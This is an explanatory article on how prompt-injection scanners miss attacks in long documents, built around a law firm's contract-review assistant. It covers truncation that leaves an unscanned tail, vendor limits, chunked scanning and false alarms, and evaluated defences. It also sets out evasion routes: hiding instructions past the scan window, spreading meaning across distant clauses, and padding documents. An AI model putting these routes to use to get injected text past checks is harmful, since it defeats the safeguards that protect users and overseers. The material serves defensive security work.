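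## What happens when the scanner reads less than the model does?

The law firm's scanner reads the first 512 tokens of each contract, and the main model reads all 100,000. At about 400 tokens to a page, the scanner covers a page and a quarter, which in many contracts is the title, the parties and the first few definitions, so an instruction on page 180 reaches the model unchecked.

The scanner has therefore read about 0.5 percent of the model's text, a share called coverage. The remaining 99,488 tokens, which are beyond the scanner's limit but still reach the main model, are called the unscanned tail.

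A scanner's verdict can depend only on the text it reads. If two contracts begin with the same 512 tokens, this scanner gives them the same score, whatever the other 249 pages contain. A "safe" verdict means only that it found nothing in the first page and a quarter. The other side's lawyers could put instructions in any later clause without changing that verdict, and models also follow instructions that appear late in a document.

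### How a default setting creates the gap

The cut often happens in the scanner's tokenizer. Many developers run small classifiers with software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and its tokenizers can shorten any text that exceeds a model's limit. *Threat-model bundle* (2026), a developer's design record for an injection detector, notes that they keep the beginning and cut the end by default. A developer may turn truncation on only to stop long inputs from causing errors. The classifier then receives 512 tokens and returns a score in the same format as for a complete document, while the application sends the full text to the main model. Because truncation doesn't cause an error, it doesn't appear in the error logs.

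Changing which part of the input the tokenizer keeps only changes which part the scanner misses. *Threat-model bundle* rejects keeping only the end, because the scanner would miss attacks at the beginning and in the middle, and rejects keeping both ends, because an attacker can put the attack in the middle. OpenGuard, a small project that uses a language model to inspect prompts, reads at most the last 8,000 characters of the conversation by default, according to its *LLM Input Inspection*. If the firm's 400,000-character contract came last in the conversation, OpenGuard would not read the first 392,000 characters of it.

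Testing can easily miss the problem. The same design record estimates that 95 percent of the attacks in its training data are under 500 tokens, so nearly all of them fit in a 512-token window. It estimates that the median sample in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents, is 1,000 to 3,000 tokens long. A scanner with a 512-token window can therefore do well on short attacks like those in the training data and never read the attack in a BIPIA sample.

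### The Protect AI detector

In an early public report, *Long text is systematically not detected*, the user gabrieleai wrote that a detector from the security company Protect AI missed an injection pasted after almost any Wikipedia article. The detector, released on Hugging Face, is based on DeBERTa, a BERT-type language model from Microsoft. A maintainer replied that the context limit of BERT models was one of the reasons. The team planned to try longer windows, but the maintainer thought it better to change how the software splits the text, and pointed to code that did this in LLM Guard, Protect AI's open-source toolkit.

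The context limit may not explain the example in the report, however. The Wikipedia text and the injection total roughly 1,900 characters, or about 475 tokens at four characters per token, which would just fit in a 512-token window. If so, the detector read the injection and still missed it, perhaps because the harmless text around it weakened the signal. With a full-length article, the injection would be outside the window and the detector could not have caught it.

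Protect AI later released a second version of the detector. According to the company's *Prompt Injection Scanner*, the LLM Guard toolkit uses this version and has a setting for how it feeds text to the model. AppSec Santa's *LLM Guard* reports that Protect AI no longer develops or maintains the toolkit or its models, though the package can still be installed. In May 2026, *Threat-model bundle* still described the detector as deployed with a 512-token limit, with any text past the limit cut off. It warned against treating low scores on long documents as a measure of the detector's ability, because they would partly reflect this truncation.

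Newer classifiers can read more. ModernBERT, the model chosen instead in the design record, has a window of 8,192 tokens, which would raise coverage of the firm's contract from 0.5 percent to about 8 percent.

### What the makers of current scanners document

Widely used scanners have input limits that differ by more than a factor of a hundred, and they handle longer text differently. The table also includes F5 AI Gateway, which passes requests on to models, because it splits long text automatically.

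| Scanner | Limit for injection checks | Above the limit | Share of the firm's contract within one limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 512 tokens | Depends on the operator's code; Meta recommends splitting | 0.5% |
| Azure Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | 10,000 characters for the prompt, and 10,000 in total for up to five documents | Error | 2.5% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 65,536 tokens | Reports a skipped check, unless it finds a match | 66% |
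| Bedrock Guardrails (Amazon) | No maximum text length stated for the direct scanning interface | Not stated | Not stated |
| F5 AI Gateway | 32 to 512 tokens per piece, 128 by default | Splits automatically | 0.1% per piece at the default size |

Meta advises developers using *Llama Prompt Guard 2* to split prompts that exceed its input limit and scan the segments in parallel. Prompt Guard is a model rather than a complete service, so the developer has to do the splitting. Meta doesn't describe what happens if the developer skips this step, and the result depends on the software that runs the model.

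The Azure limits come from Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. The preview documentation, *Prompt Shields*, stated that longer input causes an error. The later page lists a "400 Bad Request" error and advises developers to check the length of their text. An error at least makes the gap visible. But Microsoft also builds Prompt Shields into Foundry, its platform for running models, and the documentation there gives neither a scanning limit nor a rule for longer text. An operator can't assume that the standalone service's limit and error apply in Foundry.

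Google has raised the token limit for Model Armor's injection checks and now reports when a check is skipped. An older page, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, gives a limit of 2,000 tokens, above which detection became less accurate "but no error is returned". A later version of the documentation gives a limit of 10,000 tokens and lists an explicit status for skipped checks. The limit is now 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters according to Google Cloud. If text is longer than that and the filter has found nothing, the result is EXECUTION_SKIPPED instead of NO_MATCH_FOUND. The token limit does not apply when Model Armor scans streaming text in real time.

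The new status only helps if the application acts on it. TrueFoundry's *Google Model Armor*, the guide to another gateway, describes a rule that blocks content when the overall result is MATCH_FOUND. An application with only that rule would treat a skipped check like a clean one. Model Armor's filters also have different limits. The sensitive-data filter reads about 130,000 tokens of English, so it can scan the firm's whole 100,000-token contract, but the injection filter would skip the document because it is too long.

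AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) gives no maximum input length for Bedrock. The API returns two character counts, "guarded" and "total", and dividing the first by the second gives the share of the text that the guardrail covered. AWS doesn't explain in that document when the two counts differ, so an operator should test this with a long document.

Bedrock also has rate quotas, which limit how much text it scans per second. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) raised one of them from 25 to 200 text units per second in some regions. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, so the firm's contract would use two seconds of the higher quota. The old quota allowed up to 25,000 characters per second. In *feat(guardrails): chunk large Bedrock guardrail requests to avoid 429*, the developer giulio-leone reports that a single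 call can contain at most 25,000 characters, and that longer calls return a "too many requests" error. The match suggests that the developer hit the rate quota rather than a fixed limit on length.

Software around a scanner can split long inputs if the scanner doesn't. According to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the AISIX gateway splits long text into calls to Azure of at most 10,000 characters each and never truncates it. The firm's contract would take 40 calls. F5's *Prompt Injection* describes automatic splitting into overlapping pieces, but the gateway skips system messages and the model's own messages by default. A document that an application puts in one of those messages would have zero coverage, however short it was.

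### How web firewalls treat the rest of a request

Web application firewalls check requests to a website for known kinds of attack, and they too inspect only part of a large request. The body of a request is the part that carries uploaded text or files. For some services, AWS WAF, Amazon's firewall, inspects the first 8 KB of the body. For others, including the gateway that connects Amazon's AI agents to tools, it inspects 16 KB by default and can inspect up to 64 KB. AWS notes that if the firewall allows a request, the whole request goes through, including the part the firewall couldn't inspect. The firewall would inspect about 2 percent of a 400 KB contract with an 8 KB limit and 16 percent with a 64 KB limit.

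The operator can choose how each rule treats a body over the limit:

| Option | What AWS WAF does | Result if the rule blocks attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Inspects the part within the limit | The rest passes uninspected |
| Match | Treats the request as an attack without inspecting it | The firewall blocks the request |
| No match | Treats the request as harmless under this rule without inspecting it | The whole body passes this rule uninspected |

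AWS gives the example of a 9,000-byte body checked against an 8,192-byte limit. Under "Continue", the last 808 bytes go uninspected. Operators must pick an option in the console, but outside it the default is "Continue". AWS recommends blocking oversized requests in general, with narrow exceptions for those the application needs.

ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, offers a similar choice. By default it rejects an oversized request with an error. Its alternative setting, ProcessPartial, inspects the data up to the limit and ignores the rest. ModSecurity's *Have you ever wondered what exactly the request body limits mean* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a 400-byte limit and three small files, one of which contains the word "attack". The rule that looks for the word fired when that file came first but not when it came last.

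This option exists because some operators first run a firewall in a detection-only mode, which logs suspicious requests but must not block any requests, including large ones. The ModSecurity manual calls partial inspection "not ideal from a possible evasion issue perspective" but accepts it in some circumstances. The same reasoning could justify a partial scan while the law firm is still testing its assistant on its own drafts, but not once the assistant reviews the other side's drafts.

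The firewalls' main advantage over a truncating tokenizer is an explicit setting for oversized input, which an administrator can find and change. A developer using the tokenizer may not know there was a choice about how to handle such input.

### Failing open and failing closed

AWS WAF's "Continue" option fails open, letting the uninspected part of the body through, while ModSecurity's default fails closed, blocking the request. A scanner that silently truncates its input also fails open, but its result looks like the result of a completed check.

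A check can be incomplete for reasons other than length, such as a timeout or an outage, and the defaults differ between products. AISIX blocks the request if Azure's scanner fails or takes too long, while OpenGuard allows it. Citing Google's documentation, Promptfoo, which makes testing software, reports in *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that Vertex AI, Google's platform for running models, can continue without the Model Armor scanner if it is unavailable. A normal answer from the model therefore doesn't prove that a scan ran. Promptfoo recommends logging skipped and failed scans separately from clean results.

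LiteLLM, another gateway, shows how specific such a setting may have to be. Model Armor skips files over 4 MB, and according to LiteLLM's *Model Armor*, the gateway blocks these files instead of forwarding them unscanned. By default, LiteLLM also blocks attachments that arrive only as a link or file ID, because it has no content to scan. An operator can exempt these attachments without also letting through oversized files or requests that fail because of a scanner error.

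If the law firm's system failed closed with its present scanner, it would hold almost every contract for a person to review, because a typical contract is 195 times as long as the scanning window. The lawyers would soon ask someone to switch the check off. Failing closed works only if the scanner can read all of an ordinary document.

To apply either policy, the application needs three possible scan results: attack found, nothing found in the whole text, and scan incomplete. A classifier that returns only "benign" or "malicious" has no output for the third, so the code around it has to compare the length of the text with the amount scanned and set that result.

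### What the model should receive

A scanner's verdict depends only on the text the scanner reads. If the model also reads an untrusted passage that the scanner did not, the passage's author can change it to anything without changing the verdict, so the verdict provides no evidence about that passage. A sound check therefore requires that the model receive only untrusted text that the scanner has read.

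The scanner and the model also have to receive the text in the same form. Suppose the firm's scanner checks text that one program has extracted from a PDF, but the firm sends the PDF to the model's provider, which extracts the text again. The provider's program might include a comment or an image caption that the first program left out. The model would then read words that the scanner hasn't, even though both had processed the whole file. A link can cause the same problem, because the page can change after the scan and before the model reads it.

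The firm's application should therefore extract the text once, scan it and pass that same copy to the model. It should make any changes, such as removing formatting or decoding text, before the scan. It should treat tool results the same way when they arrive, because the scan of the original contract can't cover them.

Some changes after the scan are deliberate. For example, Microsoft Foundry's version of spotlighting encodes a document in base-64, a way of writing data with 64 plain characters, so that the model treats it as less trustworthy. The model therefore reads a different string from the one a person would see. This follows the rule if the scanner has read the original and the encoding adds no content. The encoding also makes the text longer, and Microsoft warns that large documents may then exceed input limits.

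Cutting the contract to 512 tokens for both components would also satisfy the rule, but the assistant would review only a page and a quarter. If the firm wants a review of the whole contract, it needs a way to scan more text.

### Why a full scan can still miss an attack

The scanner catches an injected instruction only if it reads the instruction and recognises it:

chance of detection = chance of reading it × chance of recognising it once read

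Suppose a scanner recognises 90 percent of the instructions it reads. If an instruction is equally likely to be anywhere in the firm's contract, a 512-token scan would catch it less than 0.5 percent of the time. If the attacker puts it in the unscanned part, the scan would never catch it. Scanning the whole contract would catch it 90 percent of the time in both cases, but one attack in ten would still get through.

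The 90 percent is only an illustration, and real recognition rates depend partly on what a scanner's developer wants it to find. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version also had a label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* explains that the company dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. An instruction in the contract to describe the liability clause as standard doesn't explicitly try to override anything, so Prompt Guard 2 could read all 250 pages and label them benign, which would be correct by its own definition.

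A scanner can also miss attacks because of the language they are written in. F5 warns that its detector supports only English and won't detect attacks in other languages. It tells operators to run a language filter first and reject any text that isn't in English. Microsoft tests Prompt Shields in eight languages and warns that it may not catch every attack even in those. A contract could have 100 percent coverage even if it includes a schedule in Polish that neither scanner can check reliably.

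## Does scanning a long document in chunks close the gap?

Chunking lets a scanner with a small window process a whole document. The software splits the text into pieces that fit the window, scores each piece and combines the scores. For the law firm, this would raise coverage of a 100,000-token contract from 0.5 percent to 100 percent with the scanner it already has. But every extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm, and the scanner never processes two distant parts of the contract together.

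### How a chunked scan works

*SusFactor*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a scanner of that name from the vendor 0DIN, including its chunk settings. The underlying classifier has a 512-token window. Two of those tokens are markers for the start and end of the text, which leaves 510 for the text itself. The scan has four steps:

1. The tokenizer converts the entire text to tokens, with truncation off.
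2. The software cuts the tokens into chunks of 510. Each chunk starts 460 tokens after the previous one (the stride), so neighbouring chunks share 50 tokens.
3. The classifier gives each chunk a probability of being suspicious.
4. The highest probability becomes the score for the whole document, and a score of 0.5 or more flags it.

Averaging the chunk scores would not work in the last step. If one chunk of a contract scored 0.99 and the other 217 scored 0.01, the average would be below 0.02.

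For a document of n tokens, a chunk size c and a stride s, the number of chunks is

chunks = 1 + (n − c)/s, with the fraction rounded up

The contract is 100,000 tokens long, counted in the scanner's own tokens. After the first chunk, the scan needs (100,000 − 510)/460 = 216.3 more, which rounds up to 217, for a total of 218 chunks. Because the chunks overlap, the classifier reads about 11 percent more tokens than the document contains.

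The overlap is there for instructions that fall on a boundary between chunks. Suppose a passage starts as late as possible in one chunk, on the last token before the next chunk begins. That is the chunk's 460th token, and from there to the 510th there are 51 tokens. Any continuous passage of up to 51 tokens therefore appears whole in at least one chunk:

longest passage certain to appear whole = c − s + 1 = 510 − 460 + 1 = 51

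An injected instruction can be longer than 51 tokens, which is about 38 words in English. A 100-token passage at a random place in the contract has an 89 percent chance of appearing whole in a single chunk. If a boundary splits it, one chunk contains at least 75 of its tokens, which may or may not be enough for the classifier to recognise it.

F5's scanner uses shorter chunks by default and makes each overlap half the length of a chunk. The formulas give these results for a 100,000-token document:

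| Setting | Chunk size | Overlap | Chunks | Longest passage certain to appear whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 510 | 0 | 197 | 1 token |
| *SusFactor* | 510 | 50 | 218 | 51 tokens |
| F5, default | 128 | 64 | 1,562 | 65 tokens |
| F5, largest chunks | 512 | 256 | 390 | 257 tokens |

When each chunk overlaps the next by half, the classifier processes nearly every token twice. F5 warns that too much overlap can add work without improving detection and recommends testing the settings on representative data.

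0DIN also offers its scanner as a hosted service, which uses unpublished chunk settings and returns only the highest score. Customers can't calculate the longest passage certain to appear whole in a single chunk, and they aren't told which part of a contract caused an alarm.

### How false alarms add up

A clean contract passes only if all 218 chunks pass. If each chunk has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, then

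share of clean contracts flagged = 1 − (1 − 0.001)²¹⁸ ≈ 20 percent

A scanner that wrongly flags one clean chunk in a thousand would therefore hold one clean contract in five. At F5's default setting, which splits the contract into 1,562 chunks, the same scanner would hold 79 percent of clean contracts.

To flag only 1 percent of clean contracts, the scanner would need a false-alarm rate per chunk of

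1 − 0.99^(1/218) ≈ 0.005 percent

or about one false alarm in 22,000 chunks. Even that may be too many if attacks are rare. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, a study of résumés submitted to the job site Indeed, estimate that at least 0.01 percent contain an injection. If contracts had the same rate, a scanner that flagged 1 percent of clean ones would produce about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

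Real chunks are not independent, because neighbours share text and all the chunks of one contract tend to share a drafting style, a subject and often a template. A clause requiring the parties to disregard all earlier drafts is normal in a contract but resembles an injection, and a contract with one such clause may have several. False alarms therefore cluster in certain contracts, so the scanner flags fewer contracts overall than it would if chunks were independent, but flags some kinds almost every time. With an average false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per chunk, the share of clean contracts flagged could be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if all the chunks of a contract always triggered together, to 21.8 percent, if no contract had more than one false alarm.

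The firm can avoid the independence assumption by measuring false alarms per contract. If it scans 300 clean contracts that are representative of its usual work and gets no alarms, it can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but the scanner then misses more attacks. Augey and colleagues measured this trade-off on a small classifier they had trained on résumés with synthetic injections. A threshold that caught 99 percent of the attacks also flagged 2.80 percent of clean résumés, while a higher threshold that caught 95 percent flagged 0.47 percent. On a separate set of real résumés, the same two thresholds flagged 3.52 and 1.17 percent of the clean ones.

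These rates are for whole résumés, so they don't directly apply to chunks of a contract. But if they did, even the 0.47 percent rate would flag 64 percent of clean contracts. Lowering the rate to 0.005 percent would take a much higher threshold, which would reduce detection further below 95 percent.

A high threshold may be most likely to miss short attacks. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier missed 19 of 168 real attacks, and all 19 were short and undisguised. Augey and colleagues attribute this partly to surrounding text diluting the signal from a single sentence. Shorter chunks should reduce that dilution, but the scan then needs more of them.

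*RAPIDS* handles the trade-off with two stages. The small classifier flags résumés using a low threshold, and a larger model checks the flagged ones. With GPT-5-mini as the larger model, the system caught 165 of the 168 real attacks and wrongly flagged only 3 of 1,777 clean résumés. Because the larger model read so few résumés, the average check took 115 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for GPT-5-mini alone.

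The same arrangement could suit the law firm. At a false-alarm rate of 2.8 percent per chunk, about six chunks of each clean contract would go to the larger model, which could read the pages around them before deciding. The larger model would not receive any attack that the first stage missed.

### What separate chunks can't reveal

Some text has an effect only in combination with other text. One clause of a contract may define "Excluded Losses", and another, 100 pages later, may exempt the supplier from liability for them. A reader who saw only one of the clauses could not work out what the client was giving up.

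In a chunked scan, each score depends only on the 510 tokens in that chunk. If every chunk looks ordinary by itself, even the highest score is low. But the main model reads all the chunks as one text and can connect them. In *Prompt Overflow* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in several deployed scanners.

More overlap between chunks only joins text that is already close together. Larger chunks help when the related passages fit in one chunk, but two clauses 100 pages apart would need a chunk of about 40,000 tokens. A chunked scan can therefore cover every word of a document and still miss relationships between distant passages.

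### Four defences that use wider context

Three recent papers test defences that work on the whole document. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) locates suspect passages and deletes them. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's output back to the passages that influenced it and judges those passages. Wang, Zou and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks text against written rules and can read a long document in one pass. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) keeps only the sentences most relevant to the user's question.

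The first two papers use six datasets from LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks that includes summarising reports, answering questions and completing code. Its inputs run from 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, so the longest is a fifth of the law firm's contract. For LongBench, the table averages attack success over the six datasets:

| Defence | Test documents | Attack success, without and with the defence | Usefulness on clean documents | Cost per check | Attackers who adapt to the defence |
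|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | LongBench | 39% → 11% | Within 1 point | A 20-billion-parameter model reads everything | Not the target of the adaptive tests |
| AgentWatcher | LongBench | 39% → 3% | Within 1 point | 8.2 s, measured on agent tasks | Low success reported, on code only |
| PISanitizer | LongBench | 74% → 0.3% | Unchanged | About 1.8 s | At most 4% success, on one dataset |
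| MINE | 694 documents, average 4,032 words | 76% → 0.4% | 92.5% → 92.2% accuracy, on short documents | 0.78 s, including the answer | 23% success |

The tests used different attacks and main models, so the rows are not a ranking. The first two rows can be compared with each other because their tests used the same attack and main model.

### Detectors that read the whole document

A detector with a long input window can still be inaccurate. Geng and colleagues ran two detectors built on language models, DataSentinel and AttentionTracker, on the LongBench datasets. Both flagged every document, whether or not it contained an attack, so their verdicts carried no information. Meta's Prompt Guard raised no false alarms but missed between 50 and 99 percent of the attacks, depending on the dataset. Its input window is small, so it may have missed some attacks because it never read the text containing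 them.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard did much better, with almost no loss of usefulness on clean documents. It stopped nearly all attacks that used familiar override phrases, but plainly worded instructions still succeeded in 23 percent of cases on government reports and 20 percent on news articles. The law firm's main concern is closer to the plain version, since an instruction that reads like part of the contract is less likely to attract attention.

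A smaller model can also read the whole text if it has clear rules and enough information about the task. AgentWatcher normally gives its 4-billion-parameter monitor only selected passages. When Wang and colleagues gave it the full document, plainly worded attacks succeeded an average of 6 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when it received selected passages. The monitor receives the user's task and the main model's answer as well as the document. A scanner that runs before the main model has no answer to examine, which may account for part of the monitor's advantage over GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

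### Deleting suspect passages

PISanitizer prompts a small language model to obey any instruction in the document and has it generate a single token. It then measures that token's attention to each part of the document, which tends to concentrate on an instruction if there is one. PISanitizer deletes the passage where attention is most concentrated, provided the concentration exceeds a threshold, and repeats the process up to five times. An instruction that the main model is more likely to follow should also draw more attention from the small model.

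The method removed less than one token on average from clean documents. On attacked documents, it removed 90 percent of the injected tokens, but 20 percent of the text it deleted was legitimate. Losing that text can matter in tasks that depend on exact wording. In code completion, the score after an attack recovered only to 0.37, compared with 0.42 on clean documents.

Geng and colleagues also tried six attacks designed to get past PISanitizer, some of which used full knowledge of how it works. None succeeded more than 4 percent of the time. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one question-answering dataset, and the same team built the defence and designed the attacks.

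PromptLocate, an older method that classifies many separate segments, shows the problems that scanning in chunks can cause. It blocked nearly all the attacks in these tests, but it took more than ten minutes per document and deleted so much clean text that accuracy at finding the right passage in an unattacked document fell from 100 to 27 percent. It relies on DataSentinel, the detector that flagged every clean document.

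PISanitizer can't distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for tool-using agents, from 82 to 71 percent. In 11 of the 13 cases that Geng and colleagues examined, it had deleted an instruction needed for the task, such as the details for a payment. A contract may also contain payment details or directions for giving notice. If PISanitizer deleted any before the review, the lawyer would get a review of an incomplete contract. The firm could instead use PISanitizer to highlight suspect passages and let the lawyer decide whether to remove them.

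The method also depends on the attack being an instruction. If the attack were a false statement about the contract, written as plain fact, the small model would have no instruction to follow.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

AgentWatcher runs after the main model has chosen an action or written an answer, but before the action takes effect. A separate model reads the task, the document and the proposed output in one pass. The software uses that model's attention to find the three places in the document that most influenced the output, and takes 210 tokens around each. The monitor then checks those 630 tokens against a list of rules, gives a short reason for its verdict and quotes any instruction it finds.

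The monitor therefore checks about as much text as the law firm's 512-token scanner, but AgentWatcher picks that text by its influence on the answer, wherever it appears. It also gives the monitor three distant passages together, which a chunked scan can't do. The LongBench tests didn't measure whether this helps detect attacks whose meaning is spread across a document, because each attack was a single inserted instruction.

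On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 22 percent to 1 percent or less. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 73 to 71 percent. Because each check took 8.2 seconds on one GPU, Wang and colleagues recommend running AgentWatcher only before risky actions. Contract review is an easier case because the firm would need one check per review.

The firm would have to read AgentWatcher's rules carefully before using them. In the version for tool-using agents, content from a source named in the user's request counts as benign. If a lawyer asks for a review of the other side's contract, that rule could exempt the document the firm wants to check. The default rules for other tasks don't include this exemption.

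### Keeping only the relevant sentences

MINE doesn't try to recognise attacks. It splits the text into spans of about a sentence and compares them with the user's question as vectors, like a retrieval system. It then looks for a set of spans that maximises

score = −½ log(1 − similarity²) − 0.4 × variance

Similarity measures how closely the average of the chosen spans matches the question, and variance measures how much the spans differ from one another. An off-topic sentence lowers similarity and raises variance, so the filter tends to drop it whether or not it is an attack. The variance term matters, since in short documents on Llama-3.1-70B, attacks succeeded 7.64 percent of the time when the software simply kept the five spans closest to the question, and 0.55 percent with MINE.

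Phan and colleagues also built a benchmark that isolates the effect of length. Each of its 694 questions has a short document and a long one that contain the same answer sentence. They made the long documents by using a language model to expand the text around that sentence to an average of 4,032 words. Against five standard attacks on three models, MINE kept average attack success below 2 percent at both lengths, though accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower on the long documents. RAGDefender, an earlier filter that groups similar passages without using the question, got much worse with length. On Llama-3.1-70B, attack success rose from 52 percent with short documents to 81 percent with long ones.

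Length made much more difference when the attacker knew MINE's algorithm and settings. Attack success rose from 4.76 percent on short documents to 23.20 percent on long ones, and accuracy fell from 85 to 65 percent. One possible reason is that the filter keeps 40 spans of a long document but only 5 of a short one, which leaves more room for an injected span. With a trained detector in the same test, attack success was zero, but the system answered only 23 percent of the questions about long documents correctly, because the detector discarded the text needed for the answers.

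MINE is also fast, because the main model reads so little. If a span averages 20 words, 40 spans are about 800 words, or 1 percent of the law firm's contract. That may be enough to answer a lawyer who asks how long the notice period is, but a full review needs the other 99 percent too. The benchmark doesn't measure what a full review would miss, because a single sentence is enough to answer each of its questions.

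## Should an oversized input be rejected, truncated or split?

Suppose the law firm's scanner now reads every contract in full, in chunks. The 195,000-token contract still won't fit in the context window alongside the system prompt and the space reserved for output. The application can reject it, truncate it, or split it for the main model to review in parts.

| | Rejection | Truncation | Splitting the task |
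|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | The main model does no work | One call of limited size | Several calls per document |
| Trusted instructions | The model never runs | Safe if the application cuts only the document | Safe if every call includes them |
| Coverage | Nothing reaches the model | Complete if scanner and model receive the same cut text | Complete if the scanner reads every part |
| Usefulness | No review | A review of part of the contract | A review of the whole text that may miss links between parts |

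### Rejection

Rejection is the easiest response to verify because a tester can observe it from outside. LatticeFlow AI's *Input Size Limits*, a test for model endpoints, sends a request longer than the declared limit and passes only endpoints that return an error. An endpoint that silently truncated the text and answered would fail. The test estimates length at four characters per token and adds a margin so that the request is clearly too long. A pass therefore shows that the endpoint rejects some oversized requests, but not exactly where the limit is.

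The drawback of rejection is that the firm turns away a legitimate contract of about 488 pages, and lawyers probably want help most with the longest documents. The other side could also pad a contract to keep the assistant from reviewing it. But the lawyer would know the contract hadn't been reviewed, and could read it herself or use a model with a larger window. The contract and system prompt together take 197,000 tokens, below the 272,000 at which GPT-6 Astra's price doubles, so such a model may be the simplest solution for a rare long contract.

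An application can also reject one item and process the rest. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* advises developers to leave out data that fails validation, and lists length among the criteria. Leaving out one product review among fifty loses little. But if the application leaves out an attachment to a contract, the model will answer without it, so the application has to tell the user what is missing.

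### Truncation and the text it removes

Truncation keeps the scanner and the model consistent only if the application cuts the text once, before either reads it. Suppose the scanner keeps the first 190,000 tokens of a 195,000-token contract, while the application sends the model the last 190,000. Both read the same amount, but the final 5,000 tokens reach the model unscanned.

Even with a single cut, the model never receives the last twelve or so pages. The other side's lawyers wrote the contract, so they decide what is on those pages. If they know or guess the limit, they can lengthen the earlier clauses and put an unfavourable indemnity in the final schedule. A scanner for prompt injection would find nothing, because the indemnity contains no instruction to the model. If the middle were cut instead, the lawyers could put the indemnity there.

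The same omission can happen by accident, because contracts often put prices and liability caps in schedules at the end. If truncation removes those schedules, the model may wrongly report that the contract has no liability cap.

The application should therefore tell both the model and the lawyer what is missing. For example, it could tell the lawyer that the review covers pages 1 to 475 of 488 and leaves out Schedules 4 to 6. The code that truncates the document should write this notice, because the model doesn't receive the removed pages.

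Structured data must remain readable after truncation. Oracle's A-Team, an engineering group, describes a stopgap for a tool that returned too much data. The code adds whole records until the next one would bring the total to 20,000 characters, so the result remains valid JSON. The group warns that this may return partial results, and it planned to refine the tool call itself.

The code also stops at the first record that doesn't fit, so one very long record hides all the records after it, even short ones. If outsiders can create records, for example through a web form, one of them could hide other people's entries this way. Skipping the long record and reporting that it is missing would prevent this.

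### Splitting the task

When an application splits the task, the main model reviews the document in several calls and usually combines the results in a final one. This is different from a chunked scan, after which the main model still reads the document as a whole. Two parts of 100,000 tokens that share 5,000 would cover the 195,000-token contract:

| Call | Input tokens | Maximum output tokens |
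|---|---|---|
| Review part 1 | 102,000 | 8,000 |
| Review part 2 | 102,000 | 8,000 |
| Combine the reviews | 18,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 222,000 | 24,000 |

A model with a larger window could do the review in one call with 197,000 input tokens. Splitting the review takes 13 percent more input and up to three times the output, but prefill takes less computation because attention compares each token with fewer earlier ones. On the 80-layer example model, prefill takes about 59 quadrillion operations with splitting and 78 quadrillion without it.

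Splitting needs its own limit because the number of calls grows with the length of the document. Without one, the assistant would review a ten-million-token upload in 106 parts. If the firm allowed at most four parts, the assistant could review up to 385,000 tokens, or about 960 pages.

The main weakness of splitting is that the model may miss links between parts. Two clauses placed at random in the 195,000-token contract would appear together in at least one of the two parts about 53 percent of the time. With four parts of 52,500 tokens and the same overlap, the figure falls to 29 percent. Related clauses are often close together, which makes them more likely to stay together, but a definition near the front can change the meaning of a clause anywhere in the contract.

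The application can extract the definitions first and include them in every call, but this would still miss a definition inside an ordinary clause. The combining call can't connect that clause to one that relies on the definition unless both appear in the partial reviews, so larger parts are generally better than smaller ones.

The application should treat the partial reviews as untrusted text, because an injected instruction in part 1 can influence the first review, which the model then reads in the combining call. If one part fails, the application should stop or name the missing pages, since combining only the parts that succeeded would amount to truncation.

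### What published guidance requires

The available guidance widely recommends limiting input length, but most of it gives no number and doesn't choose between rejection and truncation.

OWASP publishes the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a catalogue of requirements that auditors can test. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and Chapter 2 covers input validation. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026) describes a different edition, with 14 chapters. The input chapter in that edition called for screening external input for prompt injection, prioritising system messages over users' messages, and defining explicit schemas for inputs. A schema can include a maximum length, but the paper mentions no length requirement. The paper also criticises the standard for specifying what to verify without explaining how to measure success. OWASP warns that requirement numbers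 may change between versions, so an auditor should work from the text of 1.0 and cite the version.

OWASP's AI Exchange guide has general controls for input threats, which include resource exhaustion. Its responses to suspicious use include stopping the workflow when an attack seems likely, and trimming the prompt and continuing. It doesn't tie either response to a length limit. OWASP's separate 2025 list of LLM risks includes the advice to "ensure that inputs do not exceed reasonable size limits", but doesn't define "reasonable".

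In March 2026, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) issued *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン*, a guideline on technical security measures for AI. Its annex, *別添（付属資料）*, describes limits on input and output length as effective ways to mitigate denial of service, but gives no figures and doesn't specify what to do with longer text. The main text allows either deleting part of a prompt or refusing it, but only in response to malicious instructions.

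The ministry's overview lists checks on input prompts among the main defences against denial of service, but leaves the entry for external data blank. According to a note, a blank doesn't necessarily mean there are no measures. The law firm's contract is external data, so the firm shouldn't take the blank as a reason to leave uploads unlimited. The guideline also excludes AI agents, so it has no rule for the tool results that accumulate in a long session.

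FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires applications to validate user queries, retrieved data and tool output before passing them to a model, and to block or sanitise input in which they detect malicious patterns.

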